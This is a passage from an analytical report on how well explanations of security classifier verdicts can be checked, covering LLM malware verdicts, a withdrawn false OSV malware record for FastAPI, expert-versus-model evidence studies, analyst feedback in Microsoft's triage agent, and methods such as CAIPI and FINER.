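| GPT-5.1 | 1.0000 | 0.8778 | 0.9047 |

GPT-5.1 without retrieval scores 1 because it is being compared with itself. Any change that retrieval made to its output, even correcting an error, would lower the score. That leaves four useful comparisons. Ng and Milani Fard consider differences of 0.01 to 0.02 meaningful, and only one of the four, the fall from 0.8407 to 0.8184, is that large. These results barely support their advice to skip retrieval when the report already contains enough evidence, though the advice may be sensible.

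### Calculating the verdict from the explanation

Developers could also make the explanation part of the decision. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, compares two ways of using a language model on the same evidence about a file. In the direct method, the model returns a verdict. In the other, it returns a list of claims, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula calculates the verdict from them:

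score = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier).

For example, suspicious use of system functions has a weight of 2.2, a network address 1.0, and a benign sign such as a trusted signature −1.5. Each weight is multiplied by 1.25 for severity 4 and by 1.0 for severity 3. A file with a suspicious function at severity 4 and a network address at severity 3 scores 2.75 + 1.0 = 3.75. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores below 2.575 are benign and scores of 5.15 or more are malicious, so this file is "suspicious". Adding a benign sign at severity 3 lowers the score to 2.25 and changes the verdict to "benign".

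An analyst can therefore see exactly how each claim affected the result, which a free-form rationale doesn't guarantee. A developer can also recalculate old verdicts with new weights without running the model again, and Choi did this even for two models that their provider had withdrawn. However, the formula doesn't show why the model made the claims, and the claims can be false.

On 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, the claims method was less accurate than the direct method for all six models tested, by between 3.7 and 20.9 percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of malicious Windows programs that raised an alert fell from 99.3% to 57.7% when the formula made the decision. This loss may not be inherent to transparency, since Choi set the category weights by hand and better ones might close some of the gap. For one of the withdrawn models, the claims method was 16.3 points more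 accurate.

The ground truth was whether each program was malicious, and nobody judged whether the models' claims were correct. Even the verdicts are weak evidence of how well the models understood behaviour, because a simple classifier that used only the processor type, file size, randomness of the bytes, packing and signature reached a balanced accuracy of 93.6% on the Windows programs, above the direct method's average of 92.4%.

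### Explanations of false alarms

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tests five language models on a related task, finding attacks in system logs, which record what programs do on a computer. The benchmark has 51 scenarios. Its ground truth comes from attacks the researchers staged and from a public dataset whose attacks they checked by hand.

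They report that the explanations were fairly accurate and seldom included false details. But this finding covers only attacks that the models had correctly identified, and the models also raised many false alarms. In the public dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both recognised all five attacks in the alert-sorting task, but Gemini also flagged 116 of the 145 blocks of harmless log data, and GPT-5 flagged 12. Scoring explanations only for correct detections would leave out all 116 of Gemini's false alarms.

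Explanations of false alarms, which this leaves out, put readers most at risk. An error in the explanation of a real attack may waste time, but the alarm is still justified. If the alarm is false, as with the malware record for the Python package FastAPI in May 2026, a specific and confident explanation makes the mistake harder to notice. Anand and colleagues did read the explanations of false alarms to look for causes, and found that the models reacted strongly to unusual names and large volumes of activity.

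Karbab's test has the same gap, because all 500 programs were malicious. So does MalEval's error analysis, in which Zheng and colleagues classified failures by hand. Unsupported claims of malicious behaviour made up only 2.6% of those failures, but the sample was all malware. MalEval comes closest to filling the gap with its 25 benign apps, but it uses them to measure how often a model dismisses a false alarm, not how convincing its explanation is when it fails to dismiss one.

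## The false malware record for FastAPI in May 2026

In May 2026, the public database OSV wrongly listed a version of FastAPI, a popular Python framework for building web services, as malicious. It soon withdrew the listing. OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) still contains the explanation for the listing, which cites files, line numbers and a named package, so anyone can check each sentence against the facts.

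### How a record reaches a build system

Most programs depend on other people's packages, which an installer downloads from a public registry. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Amazon Inspector, a security service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), searches both registries for malware. It shares its findings with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that collects malware reports in a public repository named malicious-packages. OSV, which Google runs with OpenSSF, republishes the reports in a format that software can read.

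Many companies have build systems that automatically assemble and test their software after each change. A scanner in the build system can look up each package's name and version in OSV and stop the build if it finds a match. The scanner uses only the verdict, and a person reads the explanation afterwards when deciding whether the alert is real.

GitHub also imports OpenSSF's reports and can alert projects that use a listed package. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that no human reads each report before it goes out, because a review that takes days would help attackers. An import stops if it would create more reports than a set limit, and staff can reverse a whole batch at once. These are sensible protections against a flood of bad data, but a single false report about a widely used package would stay under the limit.

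### Seven hours or 66?

The FastAPI record lists a publication time of 19:14 UTC on 23 May and a withdrawal time of 13:04 on 26 May, about 66 hours later. It also shows that OpenSSF's repository did not import the report until 05:52 on 26 May. The publication time matches Inspector's timestamp to the second, so it probably marks when Inspector produced the report. Anyone who relied on OSV was therefore exposed to the false report for about seven hours, although AWS's customers may have received the alert earlier.

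The record was one of 157 that OSV withdrew, Gooding reported for the security company Socket in *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives*. All 157 came from Amazon Inspector. According to Socket, the false reports spread to security scanners, build systems and policy tools, triggered emergency reviews, and forced maintainers to prove that their packages were safe. Nobody seems to have counted the failed builds.

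### Five sentences about fastar

The explanation has five sentences, all about a package called fastar. They mix *observations* of what the files contain, *interpretations* of those observations, and a *verdict*.

The record's first sentence describes FastAPI 0.136.3 as adding an undocumented dependency, fastar, to an optional group of packages named "standard". The word "add" appears to be wrong. IBM's *fastapi-0.136.1+ppc64le1 metadata and description*, a page about IBM's build of an earlier version, already lists fastar in the same group, with the same minimum version. depscope.dev's *FastAPI*, a profile of 0.136.1, lists it too. Version 0.136.3 could have added fastar only if 0.136.2 had dropped it.

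According to the second sentence, FastAPI's README, its introductory documentation, names every package in the group except fastar. Even if that is correct, it only shows a gap in the documentation. The dependency was in the package's public metadata, where any scanner could find it.

According to the third sentence, the recommended installation command "silently pulls the unrelated 'fastar' package" onto the user's machine. The command does install fastar, but installers fetch every dependency this way, including the eight that the README reportedly names. "Silently" and "unrelated" are interpretations that make an ordinary process sound secretive.

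PyPI's *Fastar* describes a library for reading and writing tar archives, a common format for bundling files. FastAPI has a second optional group for people who don't want the command-line tool for its cloud hosting service. depscope.dev lists fastar directly after the command-line package in the standard group, but not in the corresponding place in the second group. This difference suggests that the cloud tool needs fastar, perhaps to bundle projects for upload.

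**The fourth sentence** contains the main interpretation, that "fastar" is "typosquat-shaped" and including it amounts to dependency confusion. A typosquatter registers a name close to a popular one and waits for people to mistype the popular name. FastAPI's own configuration specifies fastar, so nobody has to mistype anything to install it. The name also has an obvious innocent origin in "fast" and "tar".

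Fastar's history doesn't resemble typosquatting either. piwheels' *fastar* lists twelve releases between October 2025 and April 2026, and Fedora, a Linux distribution, packages the library (*python3-fastar*). Neither fact proves the library is safe, but typosquatting packages are often empty or trivial, as OpenSSF (2023) notes in its repository's guidelines.

In dependency confusion, an attacker typically publishes a package under the same name as a company's private one, so that the company's installer fetches the wrong package. The explanation identifies no such private package. The label matters because, under OpenSSF's guidelines, typosquatting counts as malicious only if the package itself behaves maliciously, whereas dependency confusion counts even if the package is empty. The fourth sentence's conclusion that the threat exists "regardless of what 'fastar' currently contains" therefore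 depends entirely on a label that nothing in the text supports. It also implies that there is no need to inspect the package's contents, which is the most useful check.

According to **the fifth sentence**, whoever controls fastar could run code on a very large number of machines. That risk is real, but it is much the same for any package that FastAPI depends on. It is a reason to choose dependencies carefully and has no bearing on whether fastar is malicious.

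The verdict appears in the record's title, "Malicious code in fastapi (PyPI)", and in a category for packages with embedded malicious code. The five sentences don't state the verdict or identify any malicious code in FastAPI or fastar. The only file listed as evidence is the configuration file that names the dependencies.

Attackers do compromise popular packages, and a dependency is a good place to hide malware, so an unfamiliar dependency in a package with about 104 million weekly downloads is worth checking. But this makes the explanation only a lead, and the next step would be to open fastar and compare FastAPI with its previous versions.

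### A record that cites malicious behaviour

OSV's *MAL-2026-6364* (2026), another report from Amazon Inspector, is about an npm package named openllmapi. Its explanation describes a script that runs automatically during installation and makes Windows download and run a program from a remote domain. It also says the package has no named author, no link to a code repository, and a description that doesn't match what the script does.

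Both explanations cite a file and a line number, describe how code would reach the user's machine, and express no doubt. A reader who finds the command on line 3 of openllmapi's script has mostly confirmed the verdict, because a package that claims to be a wrapper for a web service has no good reason to run an unknown program during installation. The same check on FastAPI's configuration file, where fastar appears on line 67, confirms only that FastAPI uses fastar.

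The openllmapi text also contains interpretation, such as describing the domain as "attacker-controlled" without explaining how anyone established that. But its verdict would still be supported without that phrase or the remarks about the missing author, whereas the verdict in the FastAPI text is supported only by interpretation.

Other withdrawn reports had the same weakness. OSV's *MAL-2026-4771* (2026) describes Strawberry GraphQL, a genuine Python library, as an impostor because it depends on a package called cross-web. It attributes the harm to "whatever cross-web ships" but doesn't describe anything that cross-web does. OSV's *MAL-2026-4411* (2026), on an npm package, states that the package has no installation scripts, network code or access to credentials. That should have been a strong reason to doubt the verdict, but the report treats the package as malicious for installing others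 from the same group.

### Did anyone review the reports?

AWS describes two rounds of human review. Its documentation, *Amazon Inspector Security Research*, says the research team combines automated detection with "expert analyst review". AWS's *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm* adds that OpenSSF's maintainers rigorously review the reports before merging them into the repository.

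Socket contradicts this account, reporting that a pipeline added in October 2025 turned Inspector's reports into malware records without human validation. OpenSSF's guidelines are closer to Socket's version, since they offer to import reports automatically from contributors with good detections and few false positives. AWS (2025) reported that during a campaign involving 150,000 packages, it could automatically register each detection with OpenSSF within 30 minutes. Maintainers probably could not have reviewed that many reports rigorously at that speed.

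The records' timestamps also point to bulk importing:

| Package | Inspector's timestamp (UTC) | Import | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry GraphQL | 20 May, 17:47 | 26 May, 05:50 | 26 May, 16:40 |
| npm package in MAL-2026-4411 | 23 May, 10:27 | 26 May, 05:52 | 26 May, 21:41 |
| FastAPI | 23 May, 19:14 | 26 May, 05:52 | 26 May, 13:04 |
| openllmapi | 24 June, 02:56 | 24 June, 03:14 | None |

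The second and third imports were eight seconds apart, so nobody was reading each report as it arrived. An AWS analyst could still have read them beforehand, and had two and a half days to read the FastAPI report before it was imported. But anyone who did review it either didn't make the simple comparison with version 0.136.1 or didn't act on the result.

The most direct account of the cause comes from AWS, though second-hand. On a podcast by OpenSourceMalware, a site about malicious open-source software, co-host Paul McCarty summarised an AWS researcher's request to withdraw the reports. According to his summary, AWS had switched on new detection rules that turned out to be too sensitive. McCarty added that outsiders don't know what AWS or OSV had validated.

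Two details in AWS's records fit this explanation. By 13 May, Inspector had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm but only 12 on PyPI, all of them that week, so its detection of Python malware was very new when it flagged FastAPI. Inspector's internal report numbers also rose by 800 in the three days between the Strawberry GraphQL and FastAPI reports, whereas AWS counted 619 detections in all of April. If the numbers are sequential, Inspector was producing reports much faster than before.

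### Who wrote the explanation?

Many people assume that a language model was responsible for the false record, as the podcast's hosts did. McCarty said that everyone now uses language models inside malware detection engines to review the findings from code scans and test runs. He said a borderline package's rating can move from 49% to 51% malicious, and the package can then be reported with a text that presents it as malware.

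It is plausible that an AI model wrote the report in this record, but AWS has not confirmed it. AWS says that the last stage of Inspector's analysis uses AI models to work out a package's intended purpose, but this does not mean that a model writes the reports. The FastAPI record credits only "Amazon Inspector".

The text also doesn't show why Inspector flagged FastAPI. If an oversensitive rule fired first and a model then wrote the explanation, the five sentences may only justify a verdict already reached, like the written rationale for the sign-in alert in Sajad's phishing detector. The suspicious reading of fastar's name could have triggered the rule, or it could have first appeared when a model generated the explanation.

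### Corrections and copies

Some of the withdrawals also seem to have been mistakes. McCarty found between 8 and 15 cases of real malware among the 157 withdrawn reports, and said that AWS had begun to restore some of the reports. If he is right, 5% to 10% of the withdrawals were wrong, and a withdrawn record doesn't prove that a package is safe.

getcommit.dev's *FastAPI Was Flagged as Malware Last Week. It Wasn't*, a blog post by a company with a competing product, reports that the automation was paused. If so, it was running again within a month, since only 17 minutes separated Inspector's timestamp for openllmapi from the import. A later record, OSV's *MAL-2026-13486*, flags a package called "fastapii", whose name really is one letter away from FastAPI's. It credits an individual researcher alongside Amazon Inspector, but one such credit doesn't show that a person now checks every report.

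getcommit.dev promotes its own scores as an alternative that "can't be false positives", because they use facts such as the number of maintainers. It gives FastAPI a "CRITICAL" flag for having one maintainer and 110 million weekly downloads. Those two numbers may well be correct, but "critical" is an interpretation, and a reader could mistake it for a finding about the package just as easily as they could mistake "typosquat-shaped" for one.

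Withdrawing a record also doesn't correct its text. OpenSSF moves false reports to a separate folder and adds the time of withdrawal, but never deletes them. The FastAPI record still has its original title and all five sentences, and it doesn't include a reason for the withdrawal. Software that ignores the withdrawal field will still report malicious code in FastAPI.

Other sites republish the records in their own formats. Corgea's *Malicious code in strawberry-graphql (PyPI)* reproduces the full accusation against Strawberry GraphQL under the label "CRITICAL PyPI Malware", with no notice of the withdrawal, and prompts visitors to scan their code for the package. Vulners' *MAL-2026-4750 Malicious code in fastapi (PyPI)* (2026) shortens the FastAPI explanation to one line about an undocumented dependency that enables dependency confusion. It keeps the apparent error that fastar was newly added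 but omits the phrase "regardless of what 'fastar' currently contains", which might have alerted a careful reader that nobody had shown fastar to be harmful. An analyst who found the claim on both OSV and Vulners might take the second as confirmation, although both come from the same Amazon Inspector report.

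## Whether malware analysts and models use the same evidence

Anyone who knew Python packages could have refuted the FastAPI explanation, because it made claims about files they could inspect. But an analyst who says a ranked list of features looks right is comparing the list with the evidence they would have used themselves. This tests the explanation only if the model uses the same evidence.

### A game in which evidence costs points

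In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) recorded what people look at when they classify a program. They built an online game and recruited 38 experts, mostly from security companies, and 72 novices, who were students or beginners in hacking competitions. Each player had an hour to use sandbox reports to classify 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and nine benign.

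Every report started blank, and players could open its 15 groups of features one at a time. Some groups are static, meaning they come from the file or its records. Examples are the digital signature, the text strings and the resources (icons, menus and other data stored inside a program). Others are dynamic and record what the program did when it ran, such as its network traffic. Players began each round with 20 points and lost one for every group they opened, unless it was empty. A wrong answer earned nothing. These rules gave players a reason to open only the groups they thought they needed.

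The experts classified an average of 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly and the novices 13.7, while guessing would get about ten. Nobody got all 20 right. The experts were also faster, taking 29 minutes compared with the novices' 44. But experts and novices opened about the same amount of evidence, roughly four groups per program.

Experts and novices also opened much the same kinds of evidence. The experts most often chose network traffic, antivirus labels from VirusTotal, processes, file activity and the digital signature, in that order. The novices most often chose the same five in a slightly different order, as did both groups for the programs they got wrong. The experts' advantage therefore seems to have come from how they read the evidence.

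One of the benign programs was WinDirStat, a tool that shows what is filling up a disk. It reads many files, and its report listed five antivirus detections. But the report also showed that the program never wrote to a file, which ransomware has to do. Among players who opened the antivirus labels, 23 of 28 experts called WinDirStat benign, but only 20 of 61 novices did.

Aonzo and colleagues also report that experts looked at more features when a program was benign. They explain that an analyst has to rule out every sign of malice before calling a program safe. The data barely support this explanation, though it is sensible. The comparison covers only programs that the experts got wrong, so the benign programs in it are ones they had called *malicious*. The reported averages are 17.4 features for these programs and 14.8 for malware, but 17.4 can't be a count per program because there were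 only 15 groups to open. If the figures are totals per player, the benign one may be higher because experts misclassified more benign programs (2.3 each, compared with 1.7 malicious ones). The reported test statistic of −0.6 is also far too close to zero for the significance the paper claims.

### What the models used

Aonzo and colleagues then trained two models, a random forest and a neural network, on 21,944 sandbox reports, half of them for malware. They left out the two VirusTotal groups because they had used VirusTotal to choose the labels. Of the 20 programs from the game, the random forest classified 17 correctly and the neural network 16. Both did about as well as the average expert, although they were given all 13 remaining groups for every program.

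The researchers used SHAP to rank the groups by their influence on each model, then compared these rankings with how often experts had opened each group.

| Rank | Experts | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network traffic | Resources | Resources |
| 2 | Processes | Services | Sections |
| 3 | File activity | Header metadata | Network traffic |
| 4 | Signature | Network traffic | Libraries loaded |
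| 5 | Windows registry | Signature | Header metadata |
| 13 | Resources | Processes | Processes |

Both models relied most on resources, the feature group that the experts opened least. Processes ranked second for the experts and last for both models. The paper's broader claim, that models rely more on static features and people on dynamic ones, holds, but the difference is smaller. Four of each model's top seven groups were static, compared with two of the experts'. One likely reason is that dynamic information is often missing. In 83% of the reports, at least one dynamic feature lacked a value, often because the program didn't need that part of the system.

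When the researchers read the reports to see why resources mattered, they found that malware tends to hide another program or a large block of data there. One program in the game did this: a dropper, which is malware that installs other malware. Of the experts who classified it correctly, 96% had not opened its resources, the evidence the models relied on most.

The comparison is rough because players may have opened a group and learned nothing from it, and the game always listed the groups in the same order, which could have affected their choices. The models' rankings come from SHAP and have all the problems described earlier. Still, the difference between first and last place is large, and it appeared in two quite different models.

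Experts and models both ranked network traffic highly, but a category that broad can also hide differences in the evidence they used. One malicious program in the game contacted a domain whose name began with "phone" and four digits, hosted by a service that lets people attach a name to a changing address. An analyst would wonder why a program unconnected with phones was contacting it. The models' input included a score for how random a domain name looks, but this name wasn't random enough to stand out. If an explanation had cited "network traffic" for this file, an expert could have agreed with it while thinking of a mismatch the model had no way to detect.

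Aonzo and colleagues also retrained the models on only the five or seven groups that experts used most. They then replayed games by the five best experts, giving the models only the groups that each expert had opened. The experts had classified all of these programs correctly. With five groups, the random forest got 4 of 8 programs right and the neural network got 3 of 8. With seven groups, both models got 5 of 13 right.

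The paper describes this as worse than guessing, but 4 of 8 is what guessing would give on average, and the samples are very small. The software also filled in every unopened group with the most common values from the training data, so the models classified partly invented reports. The result shows that these models couldn't classify reports accurately from the evidence an expert selected, but models trained on incomplete reports might have.

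### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The game recorded what players opened, but not why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked analysts for their reasons in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*. In April 2025 they visited a security operations centre in German-speaking Europe and gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from the centre's records. The cases contained 24 alarms and over 30,000 logged events. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but could not use AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words.

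Three reviewers, one of whom had inside knowledge of the centre, graded the explanations. An explanation normally passed if it showed that the analyst understood why the alarm was true or false, or if a colleague could have used it. It failed automatically if the verdict was wrong. The reviewers agreed on 82% of the grades before they discussed them.

| Case | Alarm | Right verdict (of 12) | Right explanation |
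|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | False | 12 | 8 |
| 2. Developer traffic that the firewall allows | False | 11 | 1 |
| 3. Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| 4. Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| 5. Repeated transmissions over unstable WiFi | False | 9 | 3 |
| 6. Malicious script, quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts reached the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). They correctly explained 22 of those 60 (37%) by the paper's total, although the counts by case add up to 23. The paper's headline figure of 39% leaves out three right verdicts that came with no explanation. Dismissing all six cases without looking would have been right 67% of the time, so a right verdict didn't always require much understanding.

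In the second case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed the alarm, but only one gave an accepted reason, "developer test", which one reviewer had initially rejected as too vague. Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to an operating system. Moosmann and colleagues concede that this wasn't strictly incorrect, but the centre considers such downloads worth investigating, so it didn't justify dismissing the alarm.

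The verdicts used to score the analysts may also contain an error. The paper classifies the fourth case as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote says that the machine should never have produced this traffic and calls it a true alarm. If the footnote is correct, nine analysts were wrongly counted as correct.

The reviewers compared each explanation with the cause of the alarm, but could not compare it with what had actually persuaded the analyst. "Download Ubuntu" may be an accurate account of why that analyst dismissed the case. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that analysts are unaware of their reasons, although Moosmann and colleagues lean towards this view and attribute many of the correct verdicts to intuition. They also acknowledge that some analysts may have known the right reason and expressed it badly. Most participants said they had too little time, and four had been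 in the job for less than six months.

Asking analysts more questions might not reveal what they actually based their judgements on. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people lacked direct access to the processes behind their own judgements and could give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly changed.

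### What agreement proves

The game and the field study make it risky to use an analyst's opinion as a test of faithfulness. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what moved the model's score.
2. An analyst who doesn't experiment on the model can compare the explanation only with the item and with their own knowledge of malware.
3. People and models can reach the same correct verdict from different evidence.
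4. An explanation can therefore match the analyst's evidence but not the model's, or the model's but not the analyst's.

For example, suppose a model flagged the dropper because of the data hidden in its resources. (Aonzo and colleagues don't report the basis for individual verdicts.) An explanation that cited the dropper's processes and network traffic would be unfaithful, but it would probably sound right to most experts. An expert who had never opened the resources might find the faithful explanation odd.

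Comparing the two models leads to the same conclusion. Sections, the parts into which a program file is divided, ranked second for the neural network and eighth for the random forest. If both models flag a file, an explanation that attributes the verdict to its sections could be faithful to one model but not the other. An analyst who sees only the file and the explanation would give the same opinion in both cases.

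*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it. It cites earlier research on explanation methods whose output stays the same even when the model's weights are randomised. Those methods can't be explaining the model, and an analyst's opinion has the same defect if it doesn't depend on what the model did.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, allow that agreement with human reasoning carries some weight for attributions. Many attribution methods use no information about what people consider important, so if their output resembles human reasoning, the resemblance may well come from the model. The same argument doesn't apply to written rationales, because a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and can produce reasons that analysts recognise,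 whatever the classifier relied on. An analyst's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a SHAP list shows what the classifier relied on, and almost no evidence that a written rationale does.

Ju and colleagues argue more firmly that disagreement with human annotations can't refute an attribution. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% right. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the passage and the possible answers, the model gave the same answer as before 64% of the time, usually with little loss of confidence. Any human annotator would mark the question as essential, but a faithful explanation of this model might often give it little weight, and would then score badly against human annotations.

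Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Both of Aonzo and colleagues' models wrongly flagged WinDirStat, so a faithful explanation of what moved their scores might well look wrong to someone who knows the tool. If analysts rate explanations by whether they make sense, they will favour the ones that make such mistakes look reasonable.

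Experts can also make the same mistake as a model. Aonzo and colleagues wrote one of the benign programs themselves, a tool that opens websites with keyboard shortcuts. It has to intercept keystrokes, as some password-stealing malware does. More than half the experts classified it as malicious, and so did the random forest. An explanation that cited the interception would probably have convinced those experts, but their agreement would not have shown that the program was malicious or that the interception caused the model's classification.

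### Features no expert would accept

Experts do catch real faults by reviewing a classifier's most important features. If the top feature is something like "QQSV" and a specialist finds that hard to believe, there is good reason to investigate. Mohammed and Zhang judge a classifier's reliability by whether an expert relates most of its important features to a program's behaviour.

The expert's objection is a sound criticism of the model only if there is separate evidence that the model uses the feature, for example that its score changes when someone alters that feature and leaves the rest alone. Without that evidence, a strange list of features could come from a bad model or a bad explanation, and the expert's reaction doesn't show which.

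The expert also needs a specific reason to think that the feature predicts the label only because of how the data was collected. There was such a reason for "QQSV", but unfamiliarity alone is a much weaker one. If experts rejected every feature they didn't use themselves, they would reject resources first, even though malware does hide things there. In their conference slides, Aonzo and colleagues instead tell analysts to always look at a program's resources.

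That advice may be premature, because the models could have learned partly to recognise where a file came from. The benign training files came from a clean Windows 10 machine on which the researchers had installed every package in Chocolatey, a moderated software catalogue. They removed any file with more than three antivirus detections. The malware came from VirusTotal, and more than 21 antivirus engines had flagged each sample. Software from a catalogue may well have more orderly icons and menus than other harmless programs.

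Both models scored at least 0.995, where 1 is perfect, at separating malware from benign files in this dataset. They did noticeably worse on the game's 20 programs, though the researchers had chosen some of those to be difficult. The experts tended to skip resources, which could mean either that analysts neglect a good clue or that the clue is an artifact of this dataset. Testing the models on benign programs from other sources would help show which is true.

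## How analyst feedback should be used to check explanations

An analyst's opinion is a poor test of what caused a model's output, but it can test other parts of an explanation. Security products such as Microsoft's triage agent, a language-model system in its Defender software, already collect such opinions. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a company blog post, introduced it as the Phishing Triage Agent, and *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (JeffreyPinkston, 2025) announced its general release in November 2025. Microsoft has since extended it to other alerts and renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent.

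### How Microsoft's agent collects feedback

When an employee reports a suspicious email, the agent reads the text, opens links and attachments in an isolated environment, examines screenshots and consults threat intelligence. It closes the alert itself if it judges the report a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the email malicious. In both cases it adds a card with its verdict and evidence in plain language, along with a diagram of its steps.

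The diagram is useful because it records which checks the agent ran, so an analyst can see whether the agent opened a link. Microsoft describes it as showing the logic behind the classification, which goes too far, because a record of the checks doesn't show how much each result affected the classification.

An analyst who disagrees with a verdict can respond as follows:

1. The analyst changes the classification and types a reason. By default, this goes only into an audit record.
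2. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, it turns the comment into a general rule, called a lesson, and displays it. It also checks that the comment is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with earlier feedback.
3. If the analyst approves the lesson, the agent stores it and uses it as supporting evidence when it classifies similar emails.
4. An administrator can later reject the lesson, and the agent then stops using it.

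The agent also handles more than 50 types of cloud alert and three types of identity alert, such as repeated attempts to guess passwords. Support for both is still in preview, and analysts can teach the agent only about email and collaboration alerts.

This process corrects verdicts but leaves the rationales mostly untested. If the agent rightly flags a phishing email but gives a false reason, the analyst agrees with the verdict, has nothing to reclassify, and moves on. cristinadagamah writes that analysts can explain why a verdict was correct or incorrect, but the procedure in Microsoft's documentation starts with the analyst changing the classification.

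Even when the agent's verdict is wrong, the analyst's feedback is about emails, not the agent's reasoning. One of Microsoft's examples of a good comment is that emails claiming to be from benefits providers must come from a particular company address. With this feedback, the agent may classify the next such email correctly even though whatever caused the original mistake remains.

### What the published figures measure

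JeffreyPinkston claims in a blog post that the agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts, improved verdict accuracy by 77%, and led analysts to spend 53% more time on real threats. These are Microsoft's own figures, from a trial by its employee James Bono that the company published as *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The post doesn't mention that the 6.5-fold increase was in malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time.

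Bono attributes 83% of that gain to a shorter queue and 17% to analysts' knowledge of the agent's verdicts and explanations. He calculated the gain as if analysts never saw the emails that the agent had cleared, using 93 emails on which the agent had made no mistakes. When he assumed that the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, that 80% of its malicious verdicts were right, and that 20% of the emails were malicious, the factor fell to 3.1. The trial didn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the verdicts, and none of the three headline figures measures whether the explanations were correct.

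### Correcting the reasons

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, propose a way to collect feedback on the explanation itself. They call the approach explanatory interactive learning, and their version of it, CAIPI, works as follows:

1. The model selects an unlabelled item, usually one it is unsure about, and predicts its label. LIME explains the prediction.
2. A person checks both. If the label is wrong, they supply the right one. If the label is right but the explanation cites irrelevant features, they mark those features.
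3. For each marked feature, CAIPI makes several copies of the item in which that feature has a different value and the label stays the same.
4. The copies join the training data, the model trains again, and the process repeats.

The marked features address a case that Microsoft's process misses, where a model is "right for the wrong reasons". In Sajad's credit card email, for example, an analyst could mark "your" as irrelevant. CAIPI would then produce, say, five copies of the email with other words in place of "your", all labelled phishing.

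For a linear model, it is easy to see why this helps. Suppose two copies x and x′ differ only in feature j, and training pushes both to the same score. Then

w·x + b = w·x′ + b, so wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) = 0.

If the scores match exactly, the feature's weight wⱼ must be zero, because its two values differ. In practice the scores won't match exactly, so the copies push the weight towards zero but may not make it zero.

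Teso and Kersting tested the corrections on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the label in the training data but was random in the test data. A neural network trained on these pictures classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one corrected copy of each training picture raised this to 82%. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved by an earlier method that penalises the network directly for relying on marked pixels.

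This is a large improvement, but the researchers knew exactly which pixels were irrelevant, and their simulated user marked every wrongly cited feature without error. A malware analyst who marked a program's resources as irrelevant could teach the model to ignore a genuine clue. The researchers suggest giving the copies less weight when real corrections are unreliable.

Corrections also work only if the model can learn the intended rule. In another experiment, two rules about coloured squares fitted every training example equally well. Corrections steered one kind of linear model towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but barely affected another kind that was poorly suited to rules that depend on few features.

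In the paper's user study, 17 students watched a model classify small images, without correcting anything, in three sessions with identical predictions. Without explanations, 35% believed the model had learned the correct rule. With explanations that came to match the rule, 65% did, and with explanations that never matched it, 12% did. So explanations can strongly affect trust in a model even when its predictions stay the same. This effect is desirable only if the explanations are faithful.

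CAIPI can't check whether LIME's explanation is faithful to the model, because it treats LIME's list of features as the model's reasons. A person judges only whether the list contains the features they consider relevant. If LIME leaves out a shortcut the model uses, the person has nothing to mark. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times and kept the features it chose most often, which reduces random variation but not consistent errors. They also describe the explanation of a wrong prediction as necessarily wrong, although a faithful explanation would correctly show what caused the mistake.

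### FINER and security analysts

*FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) adapts explanations to malware analysts. Attributions for individual processor instructions are hard to read, so FINER lets analysts choose a larger unit, such as a function. Analysts also set how many units they are willing to inspect, but they don't correct the explanations.

FINER then changes both the classifier and the explanations. For each correctly flagged program, it finds the code that most affects the score and makes two copies of the program. In one, it replaces that code with harmless code and labels the copy benign. In the other, it replaces everything else and labels the copy malicious. For each false alarm, it makes the same two kinds of copies but labels both benign. It trains the classifier further on all these copies.

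FINER explains a verdict by running several attribution methods, adding up each method's results for each function, and combining the methods. It gives more weight to methods whose top-ranked functions have more effect on the classifier's score. It measures this effect with a version of the deletion test that replaces those functions with code from benign programs instead of zeros.

He and colleagues tested FINER on classifiers for Android malware, Windows malware and vulnerable source code. On the Windows classifier, replacing the 25 functions that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the score by an average of 0.10 before the extra training and 0.19 afterwards. The drop was 0.21 with a combination of six methods. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.4%.

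A fall of 0.21 in the score is too small to reverse a confident verdict. To lower the average score by 0.5, the researchers had to replace about 350 functions in the Windows programs and 1,000 in the Android apps. An analyst who reads the top 25 functions therefore sees only a small part of what supports the verdict.

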